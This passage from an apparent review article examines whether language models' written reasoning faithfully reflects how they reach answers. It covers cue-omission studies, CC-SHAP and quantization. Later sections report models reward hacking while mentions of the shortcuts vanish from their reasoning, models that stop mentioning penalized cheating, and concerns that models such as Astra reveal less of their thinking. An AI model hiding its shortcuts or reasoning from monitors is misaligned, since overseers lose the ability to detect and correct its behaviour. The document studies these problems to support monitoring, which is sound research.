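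The raw material was slightly harder to interpret, but that doesn't fully explain why models stated the decision less often for it than for summaries. Eleven of the models also rated how clearly each cue revealed the preference. At equal clarity, models still stated the decision about 13 or 14 points more often for summaries.

Chance may explain some of the differences. Each question has two sides, so some answers probably matched the cue by coincidence, and in those cases there was no decision to report in the reasoning. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by using only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue. But coincidences would still make up a larger share of the matches when the cue was weaker, and answers followed raw material from a tool least often (43%, against 58% for summaries in the user's message). The absolute rates are also uncertain, because using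 a second judging model gave higher rates of stated decisions for every model tested, although the main pattern held.

The omissions matter to anyone who monitors agents by reading their reasoning. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna read transcripts and estimate how far each answer had been tailored to the user. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means always ranking a tailored answer above an untailored one. Adding the reasoning to the rest of the transcript raised the score by only 0.01 to 0.02 for cues in the user's message, and made no clear difference for cues from a tool.

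Instructions didn't reliably help. When models were instructed to attribute every piece of information to its source, the gap between the two locations narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models more often followed cues in the user's message without mentioning them. Telling models that a monitor would read their reasoning had small and mixed effects.

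Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted cues. *Would this change your answer?* cites Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), who looked for contradictions between a model's answers to paired questions. For example, a model may answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. Both answers can't be true, so the reasoning for at least one of them supports a false claim. A preference for "yes" may explain the two answers better than the stated reasoning does.

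### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that many of these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. The tests only compare some of a model's outputs with others, but faithfulness concerns the computation that produced the answer. A model could behave consistently while its rationales describe a method it doesn't use, like the schoolbook addition that Claude 3.5 Haiku described.

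Parcalabescu and Frank's alternative, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the rationale, and compares the two patterns. Scores run from −1 to +1, and a low score means that the answer and the rationale relied on different parts of the input. CC-SHAP resembles Wiegreffe and colleagues' test of important words, but it gives a score for each example and requires no retraining. Both methods are limited because two outputs can depend on the same words for different reasons. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore present CC-SHAP as another measure of self-consistency, though one closer to the model's inner workings.

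Self-consistency is still worth checking, because a model that fails has given a misleading account of its behaviour. In one check, a model tries to edit a text so that its own answer would change, then receives the edited text as a new input. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) found that a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model succeeded on 64.8% of e-SNLI pairs but only 35.4% of news articles. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had also found that results depend on the model and the dataset. It concludes that people have no reason to trust free-form explanations, which such checks can't cover, more than the explanations that can be checked.

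Wang, Feldhus and colleagues mainly studied quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. They expected quantization to harm explanations in particular, because training improves a model's answers directly but the faithfulness of its explanations only indirectly. They tested six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using a version of the biased-prompt test, CC-SHAP and the editing check.

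Quantization reduced the faithfulness of explanations by at most 3.9% and their quality by at most 4.4%. Larger models kept more of their faithfulness. Human ratings fell more than the automatic measures did, with the 48 participants in a user study rating explanations from quantized models up to 8.5% lower for trustworthiness or coherence. Quantization therefore adds a fairly small problem to the existing ones, but the effect was sometimes much larger, so the researchers advise checking explanations for each intended use.

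Randomness complicates all these tests. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers to the same input, while faithfulness tests often treat a single answer as definitive. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question in 70% of runs. Two runs of the same question will then disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If a researcher adds a word to the question before the second run and the answer changes, the word may not be the cause, and a rationale that doesn't mention it may be correct. Repeating each question many times would solve this but require more computation.

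### Whether rationales count as explanations

Wang's position paper makes the most general case against counting a plausible rationale as an explanation. It concerns models that explain people's decisions, such as choices between risky options, but the argument applies by analogy to models that explain their own answers. Wang distinguishes between predicting a decision, generating a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. Each needs its own evidence, and success at the first two doesn't establish the third.

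Suppose one part of a system chooses "have fun" by some unknown method, and another part, given only the question and this choice, writes a good reason for it. This system could be as accurate and as convincing as a model whose rationales truly explain its predictions, so measuring accuracy and plausibility can't distinguish the two. Wang would give credit for an explanation only when the evidence rules out that it was produced this way. Researchers would also have to specify what the explanation is supposed to be right about, choose a test that suits it, and limit their claims to the tasks they tested.

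*From Plausible to Actionable* adds reasons to doubt rationales from language models in particular. The models may tell users what they want to hear, invent facts or reproduce biases, and any of these can produce a coherent rationale that misstates the cause of an answer.

The strongest reply comes from experiments in which rationales help an observer predict what a model will do next. Mayne and colleagues found this benefit for all 18 models they tested, and it remained when they used the models' step-by-step reasoning instead of explanations written for users. They also compared each model's explanations with those from other models that gave the same answer. This comparison is close to what Wang asks for, because a model with no access to the first one's computation is the kind of narrator Wang describes. The model's own explanations were more useful, but only by a few points.

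Mayne and colleagues attribute this advantage to self-knowledge. A simpler possibility is that two texts by the same model reflect the same beliefs. A model that has learned to treat age as a major factor in heart disease will tend to describe it that way in any text about the disease, and to rely on it in diagnoses, even if the model can't observe how it reached a particular diagnosis. A rationale that reflects such beliefs may be enough for a user who wants to predict the model's behaviour, but not for someone who wants to know whether a particular answer came from a forbidden influence.

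Mayne and colleagues also looked for patterns in the explanations that misled every simulator. When the models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's education made such failures about 1.4 times as likely, and changing their occupation about 1.25 times. Changing sex, race or age made almost no difference. The explanations therefore seem to have poorly described how the models used the most relevant facts, and the study found little sign that they concealed social bias.

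Mayne and colleagues criticize tests with planted biases because the failures those tests measure should disappear as models improve. They quote the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic reported having no viable dedicated evaluation of faithful reasoning. Gema and colleagues' results suggest that this worry was premature, at least for open-weight models. They moved the cue from the user's message to a tool and found substantial omissions in models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters.

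Another argument for rationales applies to problems that a model can't solve without writing. A standard language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it generates. If a calculation needs more steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text is then part of the computation, not an explanation added afterwards.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites Emmons and colleagues (2025) and Von Arx (2025) for the finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into a model's reasoning, measures their effect on what follows, and concludes that the causal role of the text depends on how difficult the task is. This fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that reasoning mattered most for algebra.

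Text that a model needs to reach its answer may still not explain that answer to a reader. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* describes a proposal by Levy and colleagues (2025) to treat written reasoning as storage for the state of a computation rather than as a message. A model could rely on a sentence whose role in the computation differs from what a reader takes it to mean. The paper also cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that models often keep writing long after settling on an answer. Some steps in a rationale may therefore produce the answer, while later ones have no effect on it.

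The dispute is therefore partly about which claim a rationale has to support. Current evidence justifies treating rationales as useful but fallible guides to a model's behaviour. It also justifies treating written steps as causes of the answer when changing the steps changes the answer. It doesn't justify assuming that a rationale includes everything that influenced the answer.

### Training that changes what rationales disclose

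If ordinary training doesn't reward faithfulness, researchers can try to add a reward for it. G-TEx, for example, guides rationales towards the words that influenced a prediction. Other attempts have had limited success. Chen, Benton and colleagues trained a model with rewards for correct answers on hard problems, hoping it would learn to rely on its reasoning and so disclose more in it. The share of hints that the reasoning mentioned rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

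Another risk of training a model on a test of faithfulness is that it learns only to pass the test. To guard against this, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* suggests training a model on one kind of explanation, such as edits that would change its answer, and checking whether other kinds improve. Improvement in the other kinds would be better evidence of a general ability to explain than passing the original test.

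Training can also make reasoning less informative, even when nobody intends it. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes models trained in simple artificial environments with a penalty on some property of their final output. The property also disappeared from their reasoning, although the penalty did not apply there. In one case, models were penalized for mentioning a certain form of cheating in their output, and they stopped mentioning it in their reasoning too.

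When Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, it reported the effect of training that put pressure on the reasoning itself. Google estimated this effect by looking for reward hacking, which means earning reward through shortcuts instead of doing the task properly, in a small existing training run that was not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the model's safety work, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

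During training, words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. Measuring only the words in the reasoning would have suggested that the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These percentages are shares of the shortcuts, not of all the model's solutions. If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were about 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

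Avoiding such pressure may not be enough to keep reasoning informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two abilities that could make written reasoning less reliable. One is solving problems without writing any reasoning, which makes the text less necessary. The other is controlling what the reasoning looks like, which could let a model leave things out.

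Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could do more without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their written reasoning. A model with either ability doesn't necessarily reason unfaithfully, and OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning. Based on both, OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. But the trend may differ between companies. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, has more control over its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark for such control didn't exist yet.

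OpenAI's Astra had already started a public debate about this. According to The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, a technique that improved the model's performance also made it reveal less of its thinking. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers saw less of the model's reasoning in its visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. In a 2025 paper, he and his co-authors had asked developers to measure and report how well people can monitor their models' reasoning, and the European Union's code of practice provides for such reports to the EU's AI Office. If models keep getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, the argument that their written reasoning is faithful because they need it will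 apply to fewer tasks.
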